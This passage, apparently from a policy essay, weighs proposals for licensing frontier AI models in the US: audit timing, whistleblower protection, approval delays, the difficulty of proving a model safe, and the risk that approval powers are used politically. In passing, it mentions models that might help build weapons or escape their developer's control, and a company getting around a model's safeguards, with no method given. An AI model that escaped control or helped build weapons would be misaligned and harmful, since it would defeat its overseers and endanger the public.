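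None of these penalties matters if the regulator discovers the offence too late. The 72 hours in the July FRONTIER Act begin only after an auditor has found the problem. If auditors visited twice a year, an offence would go unnoticed for three months on average, even if every visit exposed every offence. Permanent evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, could notice within days that engineers were using an unapproved model, but they would need access to the developer's computer systems as well as its offices.

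Employees might notice even sooner. The *Great American AI Act*, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, protected whistleblowers across the whole industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill dropped this protection. The bill let any member of the public send the government a confidential report, but an employee who did so could still lose their job.

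Some outside checking may begin without a new law. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Whether the auditors deter anyone will depend partly on how much they can see and whom they report to.

### Delay, large firms and risks that are hard to measure

Critics of licensing say that waiting for approval also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and for high blood pressure only in 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but seldom for the deaths of patients who never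 received a useful one, and an AI regulator would face the same pressure.

Salvador replies that reviews can become faster. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved more drugs. He also proposes that the agency plan its tests while the model is still training and check results as they arrive. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure early access, which the critics also support.

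These measures would help, but the FDA took four decades to improve, and an 11-month review would outlast the hypothetical developer's model. An AI regulator would have to be fast from the start. That takes staff, and the FAA has more than 1,400 people working on aircraft certification. Sexton reports that CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and he wants at least $100 million a year.

The essay also predicts that licensing will favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. Salvador thinks this is a minor problem because only a few rich companies can train frontier models, and the government could subsidise new companies. But he also cites a projection that the cost of matching the capabilities of a model at his threshold will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028. Unless the agency raised the threshold, it would soon be reviewing small companies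 too.

Rewarding a good record could make this problem worse. The FDA has reviewed drugs from familiar companies faster, and a new AI developer has no record. The regulator could start newcomers in good standing and remove that standing only for misconduct, as long as it treated a new subsidiary as part of its parent company.

The hardest objection to Salvador's scheme is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. The FAA can require that a commercial rocket launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast combined. Regulators have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Some dangers may not be on any list of requirements, and several minor faults might combine into a serious one. Salvador himself considers it a deep problem to choose the right requirements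 and show that a model meets them.

Sexton replies that a regulator may not need exact probabilities. It could require developers to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as long as the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. It could also learn more by testing models in a closed environment. He accepts that calling a model safe is an assessment and not a scientific fact, so he wants oversight to continue after release.

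The future-approval incentive depends less on solving this problem. A regulator that can't tell whether a model is safe can still rerun the developer's tests to check whether it reported the results truthfully. It could punish false reporting even when experts disagreed about what the results meant. But the threat of punishment would do little for public safety if the tests missed the most serious dangers, because a developer could report everything honestly and still release a harmful model.

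Developers can't protect their record if vague rules leave them unsure what would damage it. This is a problem even for reporting rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Using approval for unrelated ends

A government that can hold back a model's release may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Critics of licensing can point to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. The designation arose from Anthropic's dispute with the government over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

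Two courts have ruled differently on the government's response. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

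Neither case was about a safety test or permission to release a model. Both rulings could be right, because the designations rested on different laws. But they show how much the reach of an official power depends on its wording. Almost any developer that runs its own models can influence them, so a standard this broad lets officials choose from many companies to act against. The government could reply that by asking for limits on military use, Anthropic had shown it might use its influence.

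If a regulator had equally broad discretion over releases, an honest company could lose its approval for offending the government, while a dishonest one might keep its approval by being useful to the government. Developers would then gain more from seeking political favour than from testing accurately. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that requiring approval for tools that generate speech sounds like prior restraint, or government censorship before publication. A regulator limited to dangers such as biological weapons would be easier to defend than one that could judge a model's political answers.

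Supporters reply that officials already have this kind of discretion. Sexton points out that the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 followed a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the model's earlier safety testing. He asks whether the government would have issued the same order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says had similar capabilities. In his view, a law with published standards and independent evaluations would limit the government's power over releases more than extend it.

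How well an approval law protects against political decisions depends on how Congress writes it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so its protection would depend on the standards and appeals it contains. The Senate negotiators' draft would let developers challenge a decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court first, which protects developers better but could leave a dangerous model in use while the judge considers the evidence. The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon also suggests that a court may not be much of a check when the law is broad and the government cites national security.

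Congress could combine speed with some protection by letting the regulator suspend a model immediately, for a short period that only a judge could extend. The law would list the permitted reasons for suspension, so that the judge could check whether one applied. Under a 14-day limit, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence to keep the model unavailable for the full 19 days.
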